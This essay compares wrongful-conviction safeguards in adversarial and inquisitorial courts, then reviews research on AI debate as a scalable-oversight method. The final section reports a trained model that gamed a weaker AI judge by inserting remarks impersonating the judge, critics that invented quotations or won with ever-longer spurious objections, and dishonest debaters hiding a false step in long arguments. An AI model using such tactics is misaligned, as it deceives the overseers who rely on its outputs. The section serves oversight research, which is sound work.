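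A fair test of the two procedures would need people trained in both roles, and they would be hard to find. Judges in common-law countries have little practice in leading an examination, and continental lawyers have little in cross-examination. Germany has allowed cross-examination since 1877, but Damaska reported that its courts did not use it. In the 1960s, a Croatian court let the parties question witnesses in place of the judge, because the republic's chief justice had admired the practice in America. Damaska called that poorly prepared attempt a fiasco.

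To resemble Outreau or Kern County, the design would also need false accounts that support each other, as they did in those cases. A single planted liar among honest witnesses would contradict the rest, and a judge could catch the lie by comparing their accounts. Researchers could produce matching false accounts by having the same interviewer put leading questions to several witnesses, or by letting the witnesses talk to each other before they testify. They could then test whether a judge leading the questioning is more likely to discover why the witnesses agree than a lawyer whose client stands to lose if the reason isn't found.

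## Do national records show one system convicting fewer innocent people?

Researchers can't compare real verdicts with a film of the crime, as they could in Damaska's proposed experiment, but they can count the convictions that courts or governments later overturned. On this count, the United States looks far worse than Europe. Roach's comparative study of wrongful convictions, *Justice for Some* (2025), counts more than 3,600 people whose convictions American authorities corrected between 1989 and 2024. The European Registry of Exonerations, which goes back to 1970, contained 144 cases in May 2026, according to *European exonerations* (2026). The American National Registry of Exonerations recorded 147 in 2024 alone, according to its *April 2025 newsletter* (2025).

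National records do not show whether judge-led (inquisitorial) courts, which are traditional in most of continental Europe, convict fewer innocent people. An error enters these records only if someone discovers it and an authority agrees to correct it, and countries differ greatly in how often that happens.

### Known errors and actual errors

The number of known wrongful convictions is the number of convictions, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of those errors that are discovered. A register gives only this total, which can be misleading, as a comparison of two hypothetical countries shows.

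| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent people convicted | 100 | 300 |
| Share of these errors that come to light | 20% | 2% |
| Known errors | 20 | 6 |

Southland convicts three times as many innocent people as Northland but has less than a third as many known errors. If it then sets up a commission that raises the share of errors uncovered from 2% to 10%, known errors will rise from six to 30 a year. Southland's courts will seem five times worse, although its trials have not changed.

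The United States has recorded about 25 times as many wrongful convictions as Europe. If both had convicted the same number of people and made mistakes equally often, explaining that gap would require American errors to be 25 times as likely to be discovered. The United States has one of the world's two largest prison populations, so it probably convicts more innocent people in total. But a good part of the gap may come from differences in how hard people look for wrongful convictions.

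American lawyers founded the first Innocence Project in 1992 to help convicted people overturn their convictions. *Comparing Injustices* (Grunewald, 2014) found no established equivalent in Germany. The European register of exonerations opened only in 2024, with 115 cases from 17 countries (Irish Legal News, *Submissions invited to new European Registry of Exonerations*). It had 139 cases from 20 countries by November 2025 (De Beuf and Otgaar, 2026, *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium*).

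None of the 139 came from Belgium, and Belgian journalists and lawyers had argued that their country had no wrongful convictions. De Beuf and Otgaar followed up the work of the late journalist Jos Cels by searching the official gazette and newspaper archives. They found 28 cases between 1830 and 1963 in which the Belgian authorities had cleared 33 people. The European register starts in 1970, so these cases leave its Belgian total at zero, but Belgian courts probably kept making mistakes after 1963.

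Yearly changes in the number of exonerations also don't show whether courts are convicting fewer innocent people. The American register had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025 by early April 2026, a third fewer than for 2024, according to figures that HL (2026) reposted on a forensic science blog. People cleared in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to imprisonment, so most of their trials took place long before. The drop in exonerations therefore doesn't mean that courts became more accurate in 2025.

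### Differing definitions of an error

Countries also disagree about when a conviction counts as wrong. American courts often expect a convicted person to prove innocence. Troy Davis, convicted in Georgia of killing a police officer, could not convince a federal court that he was innocent, although almost all the witnesses against him had withdrawn their testimony, and Georgia executed him. Roach thinks English courts would very likely have found the conviction unsafe. In 2023, Australian authorities overturned Kathleen Folbigg's convictions for killing four of her children because new evidence raised a reasonable doubt about her guilt.

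Maastricht University's *EUREX* explains that the European register includes people convicted by final judgment whom an authority later acquits of all charges. The relatives of the German farmer whose body was found in the Danube would qualify. However, the court that acquitted them at the retrial still believed that one or more of them had played a part in his death, but said nobody could prove it.

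Outreau was one of France's worst judicial failures, but it would add nothing to the French total, because the second court cleared the six innocent people before their convictions became final. Kern County adds 20 to the American total. This difference is partly fair to France, since its appeals left fewer innocent people with convictions, but it doesn't reflect how badly the first Outreau trial went.

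The number of known wrongful convictions also depends on what kind of evidence survives. DNA can show years later that the wrong man went to prison for a stranger's attack, but only if someone kept a sample and someone orders a test. In England, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible wrongful convictions, delayed the correction of some cases by failing to order tests. Its chair resigned in early 2025.

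DNA is much less useful when the accuser knows the accused and the dispute is about whether any crime took place. Roach reports that 40% of the convictions in the American register at the end of 2024 were for crimes that never happened. The false stories in the mass abuse cases mostly belong to this group. With no laboratory test to expose these stories, people convicted because of them may have to wait, as Stoll did, for witnesses to retract.

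Registers also over-represent serious offences. Most people in the European register were convicted of homicide, and on average they waited nearly twelve years to be cleared. People serving long sentences have a strong reason to keep contesting their convictions and may attract a journalist or a volunteer lawyer, while people fined for a minor theft usually lack both the motive and the help.

### Convictions without a full trial

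Many of those smaller cases never reach a proper hearing. In Switzerland, a prosecutor can issue a penal order, a written conviction and sentence that becomes final unless the accused objects in time. No court has to hear the evidence. Gwladys Gilliéron, a Swiss legal scholar, has traced much of the country's wrongful conviction problem to such summary proceedings. An innocent person may let an order stand because objecting seems more trouble than paying, and these convictions don't appear in a register of murder cases.

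Guilty pleas have a similar effect in adversarial systems. English courts wrongly convicted between 700 and 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, because the Post Office relied on a faulty computer system for its accounts. The University of Exeter's *False Guilty Pleas And The Post Office Scandal* looks at 39 who won their appeals. Of these, 35 had pleaded guilty to at least one charge, so no trial tested the evidence for those charges.

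Inquisitorial courts traditionally have to examine the evidence even when the accused confesses. Roach considers this an advantage, but a diminishing one, because countries with inquisitorial traditions have begun to encourage guilty pleas to save time. China has done so since 2018, yet he finds no false guilty pleas among the convictions it has corrected. Such pleas have probably occurred there without being detected. False guilty pleas are also hard to correct under English law, because a 2022 Court of Appeal decision in effect requires anyone who wants to undo an otherwise valid plea to prove their innocence. As a compromise, judges at the International Criminal Court can require the prosecutor to call evidence in support of a guilty plea.

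This is a better argument for inquisitorial procedure than the national totals are, because it rests on a check that only the inquisitorial system performs. But false confessions are among the leading factors in the wrongful convictions in the European register, together with false accusations and perjury, so judges with a duty to examine confessions have often accepted false ones.

### Dutch trust in officials

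Most comparative researchers have studied how errors happen instead of trying to count them. The criminologists C. Ronald Huff and Martin Killias edited two collections of this work (2008 and 2013), which found similar immediate causes in many countries, including mistaken witnesses and misunderstood expert evidence. In the first collection, Zalman's *Adversary System and Wrongful Conviction* (2008) argued that jury trials have contributed to wrongful convictions even when everyone followed the law.

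De Beuf and Otgaar warn that a factor common in wrongful convictions may not have caused them. To test whether it did, researchers would have to compare wrongful convictions with accurate ones or with near misses, in which an innocent defendant escaped conviction. Case studies rarely do this, but they can show where a safeguard failed.

In *Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust*, Brants and Field (2016) use them to compare the Netherlands with England and Wales. They argue that lawyers in each country trust a traditional strength of their own procedure so much that they fail to notice when it is missing. The Dutch trust officials to investigate impartially and to correct one another. A prosecutor compiles the case file, and the trial judges read it and lead the questioning. The defence can suggest further inquiries but is not expected to run its own investigation, and the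 law guarantees it the full file only from ten days before the trial.

Under Dutch case law, judges must assume that the file contains everything relevant unless a gap is obvious or the defence can point to one. But a lawyer who could not investigate will seldom know what is missing. In the bakery case, Paul's lawyer would have to show that the file needed a report on the oven even though no one had examined the oven yet.

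By the early 1990s, the Dutch authorities had acknowledged only two miscarriages of justice, from 1923 and 1984. The psychologists behind the theory of anchored narratives then suggested that there might be scores more. Almost the entire Dutch legal profession dismissed their research as unscientific.

The Schiedam park murder made that confidence harder to defend. An attacker had killed one child and injured another. The police focused on a passer-by known to be a paedophile, who confessed after long interrogation and soon retracted it. He did not match the surviving child's description, nobody found his DNA at the scene, and his alibi left him almost no time to commit the crime. Two courts still convicted him, rejecting the child's account and accepting an unlikely explanation for the unidentified DNA on the body.

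Scientists at the state forensic laboratory had twice told the prosecutors that they seriously doubted the man's guilt, but the scientists left these doubts out of their report. The prosecutors did not tell the court or the defence about them. The scientists also used the case as an example of a wrongful conviction in a course for about 200 police officers and prosecutors. One person who attended made this public and lost his job.

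Another man, whose DNA did match, had meanwhile confessed. A month later, the Supreme Court refused to reopen the case because it saw no new evidence. Journalists eventually discovered the confession, and the authorities released the innocent man.

Even a second hearing of the facts did not help, because the appeal court relied on a file that left out the scientists' doubts. An English defendant would have had the right to his own expert, who might have drawn attention to the unidentified DNA, but a publicly funded lawyer might not have hired one.

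The case of Lucia de Berk, a nurse whom Dutch courts sentenced to life for murdering children in hospital, is more troubling in one respect, because Brants and Field think nobody broke any rules. There was no direct evidence against her, and she never confessed. The appeal court rejected the statistical evidence that had helped convict her at first, but an expert the defence had requested then testified that someone had deliberately killed one of the children. The court found support in her diary, where she had written of a "compulsive behaviour" she had to stop. She said she meant reading tarot cards for dying patients.

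The court inferred from that one death that she had committed the other murders too. The case for those murders therefore relied on the first, although several suspicious deaths may look like independent pieces of evidence. If a court is 80% sure of one killing and infers the rest from it alone, it cannot be more than 80% sure of any of them, however many there are. A later review found that there had probably been no murders at all, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

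Dutch reforms after these cases mostly strengthened the officials' checks on one another. Any doubts that forensic scientists report must now go into the file, and since 2012 courts have been able to reopen a case because of new expert insight. Someone convicted of a serious crime can also ask the procurator-general at the Supreme Court for a fresh investigation. Resistance to outsiders lasted longer, and it was 2016 before all suspects gained the right, under pressure from European law, to have a lawyer with them during police questioning. The planned legislation would restrict what the lawyer can do there.

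### English trust in the defence

English procedure relies on someone outside the police to build a rival case. Brants and Field found only one substantial study of how defence lawyers in England and Wales search for evidence. Its researchers, led by Mike McConville, spent a combined 198 weeks observing lawyers in the late 1980s and early 1990s and saw only eighteen interviews with possible defence witnesses. Lawyers usually waited for the prosecution's papers and asked the client to comment on them.

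Most cases in that study were presumably routine, and practice may have changed since. But later miscarriages of justice in serious cases followed the same pattern. Ivan Fergus named four alibi witnesses in his first police interview. Prosecution lawyers asked the police seven times to trace them, but the police did nothing in the six months before the trial. The defence did not find the witnesses either. Sam Hallam's lawyers did not examine the photographs on his mobile phone, which turned out to matter.

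Disclosing the police's material to the defence is supposed to make up for its smaller budget, but defence lawyers still have to recognise what is important. One of the men wrongly convicted of murdering Lynette White in Cardiff had witnesses who placed him in a pool hall 20 minutes after her death. Their statements were in the unused prosecution material, but nobody on his side saw their significance. The legal aid scheme that Brants and Field describe pays solicitors by the number of pages, not the time they spend reading them.

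The English Court of Appeal assumes that the defence had a fair chance to present its case at trial. It generally wants fresh evidence, so if a lawyer failed to use evidence that was available at trial, the mistake can be hard to correct. A parliamentary committee recommended a review of these rules, aimed at letting the court overturn a conviction it seriously doubts even without new evidence, but the government refused. One former Lord Chief Justice had argued that juries have the advantage of watching the witnesses, although psychological research suggests that watching them does little to help people detect the truth.

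These cases cannot show whether Dutch or English courts convict more innocent people, but they make it harder to believe either country's explanation of why its system is safe. In the Schiedam case, officials had the means to clear the defendant, but there was no strong outsider to make them do it. Fergus had a lawyer who was entitled to investigate, but nobody found his witnesses.

### The case for German procedure

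Grunewald argues that German procedure is better equipped than American procedure to filter out innocent people. German officials have to pursue the facts throughout the process, and the law continues to protect that aim after the verdict. Most convicted defendants can have a new trial and present new evidence there, and a lawyer can apply to reopen a case long after the conviction has become final. He thinks the American system as a whole gives the search for truth much less support.

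His own main example shows how this can fail. In the Danube case, the farmer's wife, his two daughters and the elder daughter's fiancé all confessed to killing and dismembering him. None had an IQ above 70. They withdrew the confessions once they had lawyers, and searches of the farm had found no trace of blood, but the court convicted them anyway. Judges at first refused a retrial even after firefighters pulled the farmer's car from the river with his intact body inside, which showed that he had not been dismembered.

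Grunewald answers that such a failure may come from police tunnel vision more than from the design of German procedure. He admits that too little is known about German errors to settle this, and that inquisitorial systems may be particularly prone to tunnel vision, citing Kent Roach's *Wrongful Convictions* (2010). If so, tunnel vision is hard to separate from the system. The promise of a new trial is also weakest in the gravest German cases, where it matters most, because defendants in those cases can appeal only on points of law.

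Rolf Eschelbach, a judge at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, has estimated that more than a quarter of convictions for serious crimes are wrong. He gave no statistics to support this, and a former president of the same court criticised his method. The estimate is too weak to be evidence against German procedure, but nobody has a reliable figure.

Retrials offer firmer data, but only about errors that courts have agreed to reconsider. Karl Peters conducted a large study of retrials in 1970, and Leuschner, Rettenberger and Dessecker later examined wrongful imprisonment in Germany between 1990 and 2016. The Danube case would have been missing from any such study if a higher court had not overruled the judges who refused a retrial.

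The known German cases also have different causes from the American ones. Grunewald notes that mistaken eyewitness identification plays little part in them, while false accusations by supposed victims are more important. German courts may handle eyewitnesses better, but the difference may also partly reflect which errors each country has been able to find, since American DNA tests are especially good at exposing misidentifications of strangers.

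### Italy's mixture of the two systems

Italy comes closer to an experiment, because it changed its procedure. A code adopted in 1988 and in force from 1989 moved an inquisitorial system towards adversarial trial. As Lupária and Greco describe it in *Unveiling Wrongful Convictions Between the U.S. and Italy*, a public prosecutor runs the investigation and must also look for evidence in the suspect's favour. A judge then decides whether the case should go to trial.

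If it does, that judge divides the papers into two files, one that the prosecutor keeps and one that goes to the trial judge. The trial judge's file contains only records of steps that nobody can repeat, which should let the trial judge begin without a story already in mind. The parties question and cross-examine the witnesses. The judge can then ask questions, raise new issues and order evidence that neither side has offered.

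On paper, Italy's system is close to the one Schünemann and Bandilla thought best, with an active judge who knows nothing about the case beforehand. Convicted defendants also have two further levels of appeal. Lupária and Greco say the figures do not show the low number of wrongful convictions one would expect from such a system. Between 1991 and 2018, Italy recorded 153 wrongful convictions and about 27,500 cases of unjust detention.

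Those figures do not show that the mixture failed. They come from compensation payments, so they leave out innocent people who never claimed or whose claims the state refused. Some of the earlier cases may have begun under the old code, and there is no comparable figure for the years before the reform. The figure of 27,500 is better evidence of a problem with detention than with verdicts, because courts later acquitted most of those people. In many of their cases, the trial may have stopped a false accusation after the suspect had already spent time in jail.

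Italian practice has also moved away from the reformers' design. Exceptions let material from the investigation reach the trial judge, and judges often order evidence themselves, a power the reformers meant for exceptional cases. In early 2020, Italy's justice minister was still saying on television that innocent people do not end up in jail. Lupária and Greco want a national database like the American one. It could record what went wrong in each case, and researchers could then check whether judges who had seen more of the prosecutor's material made more mistakes.

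### Findley's hybrid

In *Comparative Analysis of Prosecution in Germany and the United Kingdom*, a chapter in the first Huff and Killias collection, Kessler (2008) found neither system perfect and suggested that a hybrid might be the answer. The American writer Tim Bakken also recommends looking for hybrid procedures. According to a Rutgers review of his book *The Plea of Innocence*, he claims that adversarial courts produce more wrongful convictions, but the national records cannot support that claim.

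Keith Findley, an American scholar who has also litigated wrongful convictions, proposes combining neutral investigation with challenge by the parties. Brants and Field explain why this might work by comparing trials with how scientists test theories. A scientist starts with a hunch, collects data, revises the theory and collects more, while rivals argue for other explanations. In adversarial trials, the parties argue for rival explanations, but the jury cannot order more evidence. Inquisitorial judges can order more evidence, but nobody has a strong enough position to keep proposing a different theory.

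In the bakery case, a publicly funded investigator could examine the oven as well as Paul's movements, and give both sides everything they found. Paul's lawyer could then ask for further tests and cross-examine the neighbours before judges who had not read the file. Paul would not need to pay for a fire expert, and the investigator would have to answer to someone who did not share the theory that Paul was guilty.

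A duty of neutrality would achieve little without someone to enforce it. English police already have official guidance to follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. But prosecutors cannot order them to do so, and the defence has no effective way to challenge a refusal. Dutch courts have made the opposite mistake by increasingly expecting defence lawyers to act like opponents without giving them the powers they need to do so.

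Paul's lawyer would therefore need a way to take a refused request to a judge who had no part in the investigation, before the owner scrapped the oven. The lawyer would also need recordings of the neighbours' first interviews, since even a neutral investigator can ask leading questions. Even then, the defence would depend on one team's fieldwork. If the state paid for neutral investigators by cutting the defence's budget for its own experts, the hybrid could have the weakness that the Schiedam case exposed.

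## Does debate between AI systems help a judge more than a single adviser does?

Like a court, people who check the work of AI systems may have to judge an account without having seen the facts behind it. Developers often train these systems on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training will reward both. In scalable oversight, researchers look for ways a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system.

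In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system earns a reward for convincing the judge. The proposal's central assumption is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose any false claim.

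The judge also needs to settle only the point on which the debaters still disagree at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version. A human can then check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

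### One question under both methods

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes an example debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater has to argue that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other that the family hope to make money. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

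The debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's. The first quotes Reba, a member of the family, who looks forward to a good-sized community and as many babies as they want. The second quotes Grampa, who complains that his relatives are waiting to inherit his hundred million dollars. In reply, the first debater calls Grampa's remark a personal grievance, and the second argues that Reba is talking about having children, not about a mission. The judge then picks an answer and states a level of confidence.

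In a consultancy on the same question, the experimenters might assign the consultant the answer about money. The consultant would quote Grampa and then look for more passages about wealth. Reba's remark might never come up, because even in versions that allow questions, the judge would have no particular reason to ask whether anyone in the family talks about settling on a planet.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, where a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. However, experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is a harsher test than most real use.

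### Early experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used humans as both experts and judges. Many of the experts came from New York University's debate team. The judges answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single expert advised them (p = 0.04). In about half of the consultancies where the judge answered wrongly, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of them.

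Debates between copies of the AI model GPT-4 brought no such gain. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time after hearing a single adviser. An opponent is of little use when judges can already tell that the adviser is wrong, and GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

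Stronger models changed this result. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a later version of GPT-4 on the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, and AI judges reached 76% and 54%. They also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the ones most likely to convince a judge. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from having the correct answer, which supports the assumption behind debate, at least where debaters can back up the truth with verified quotations.

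Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to win debates against copies of itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade brought no similar improvement. The team also introduced a stronger comparison called double consultancy, in which one consultant argues for each answer and the judge reads both cases, but neither consultant sees what the other has written. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and single consultancy.

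Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and the rest came from direct rebuttal. This fits the story model of jurors' decisions, in which a rival story can weaken the first without attacking it directly. The small model may also have been poor at rebuttal. In the debate about the family, each side mostly accuses the other of misreading a quotation. Debate became more accurate as the models became more persuasive, but double consultancy did not, so rebuttal may matter more with stronger debaters.

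### When the judge can see the evidence

In all these experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, so part of debate's advantage could have come from revealing passages the judge had not seen rather than from helping the judge reason. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tried tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. They then studied debate under the same condition, with no information hidden from the judge.

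The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic as strong as the proposer first agreed or disagreed with the solution, and then both argued their positions. The consultancies were the same but had no critic.

This consultant defended an answer it had produced itself, which makes the comparison fairer than the usual one, where the consultant is assigned an answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work on debate that researchers have criticised the usual version as a benchmark. A consultant forced to defend an answer it would never have given may be unusually easy to beat.

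Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when giving that verdict) and recall (the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it). If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100, because the judge never catches a mistake.

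The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) | p-value | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | < 0.001 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | < 0.001 | 88% | 91% |
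| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 0.003 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 0.23 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions seven to ten percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

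Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the critic-judge pairs that benefited and those that did not. In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was without the critic's help, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. These conditions still need testing on new models, because the explanation rests on only five pairs and was drawn from the same results it explains.

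The size of debate's gain over consultancy also depended on the judge's instructions and strength. In the first Qwen pair, the judge had instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Simpler instructions raised the consultancy score from 69 to 77 and hardly changed the debate score, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Under the original instructions, replacing that pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points, again because consultancy improved. Debate therefore helped most when the judge was much weaker than the debaters but could still use the critic's argument.

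Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairs. In 94–99% of cases, the judge gave the same verdict after seeing only the solution and the critic's first statement as it did after a full debate. Adding a second consultant did not help either. In one Qwen pair, two consultants scored 2.1 points higher than one, which could be chance (p = 0.24), and in the other they scored 5.6 points lower (p = 0.003).

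This does not contradict Arnesen and colleagues, because their second consultant always argued for the opposite answer, whereas Elasky and colleagues' second consultant defended its own solution, which could agree with the first and repeat the same mistake. Together, the studies suggest that an opposing case helps more than additional advocacy, and that one good criticism may be enough. But the critic had read the solution before responding, so its first statement was already a reply. The experiment shows that further rounds added little, but it does not show that a judge can do without any reply.

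### Judges who already hold a belief

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand, unlike a judge who has read a case file. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The final difference of about ten points was significant (p < 0.01). Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong.

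In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues extended this to less familiar subjects and compared human judges with AI ones. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics. Roughly half the human judges started with a false general belief that could mislead them on a more specific question. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to wrongly answer a question about how the United States regulated them.

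The experiments involved 507 people. Those in the main debate condition chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, one copy argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it. The AI judges followed similar procedures. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy for people and for AI judges without an implanted belief, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

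| Judge | Method | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Humans | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
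| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and guessing again would have raised its score from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that a final gap of nine points or more would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good. Rahman and colleagues' direct comparison is stronger evidence that debate helps people more than consultancy does.

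Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that their debate had not covered. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. It therefore remains unproven that a debate corrects a person's wider belief and not just one answer.

The paper's title is too sweeping about AI judges, since GPT-5.2 improved. Most of the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little. The smallest models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it offers something the judge lacks and can use.

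In another test, the experimenters instructed AI judges to adopt a true or a false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering the first group's accuracy from 92% to 75% and raising the second's from 11% to 21%. One possible reason is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, while a consultant may present only the other side. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates. The judges may also have been playing an assigned part rather than showing reluctance to change their minds.

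Combining several judges' verdicts helped when the judges were human. In a study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of human majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Panels of identical AI judges did not improve significantly, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Judges in the minority often gave in, whether or not they were right, and copies of one model are not independent judges. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

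### Training with a critic

These experiments measured how well judges assess finished answers. A developer would also train the model on the verdicts, and the model could then learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. They rewarded a model whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

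Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer and was rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The baseline was a single answer with no critic, not a consultant with an assigned side.

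The gain at the peak is small, but staying there could be more valuable, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle mistakes harder to explain. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, also in 2026, the trained model became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

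Rebuttal helped more in Kenton and colleagues' tests than in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought that model's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. A reply did not help when the judge was stronger.

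### Arguments that neither side can refute

Debate depends on whether the honest side can find the flaw in a false argument. In debates about physics questions around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that it sometimes cannot, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, one of which is false. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which claim to attack.

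Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the honest debater has no idea which one is false. If the debater can challenge only one step, they have a 1% chance of picking the false one. A judge who treats a failed challenge as a sign of truth will nearly always accept the false argument. Courts face a similar difficulty when they draw conclusions from a party's silence. Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in their debates about stories, where a short quotation could often settle a point.

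The original theory of debate avoided the problem by assuming both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the false step. A later method, doubly-efficient debate, dropped this assumption but required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a human could check. The author of the computer program would have to document how and why every part worked. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge looks only at the disputed point.

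Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate to keep that attraction. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. The prover then has to choose a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, which the prover can divide again, until it reaches a question simple enough for a human to judge. If neither side can identify a mistake, the estimator wins. This works like a burden of proof on the prover, because an argument that nobody can check fails.

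In a debate between a prover and an estimator, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims all to be true. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but this drops to about 37% if each claim is 99% likely. The argument is unstable because whether to believe it depends on a difference too small for most people to judge. If the conclusion needed only 60 of the 100 claims to be true, the same change would make practically no difference.

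The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That makes it safer but less useful, and nobody knows how many important arguments have a stable form. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who then joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

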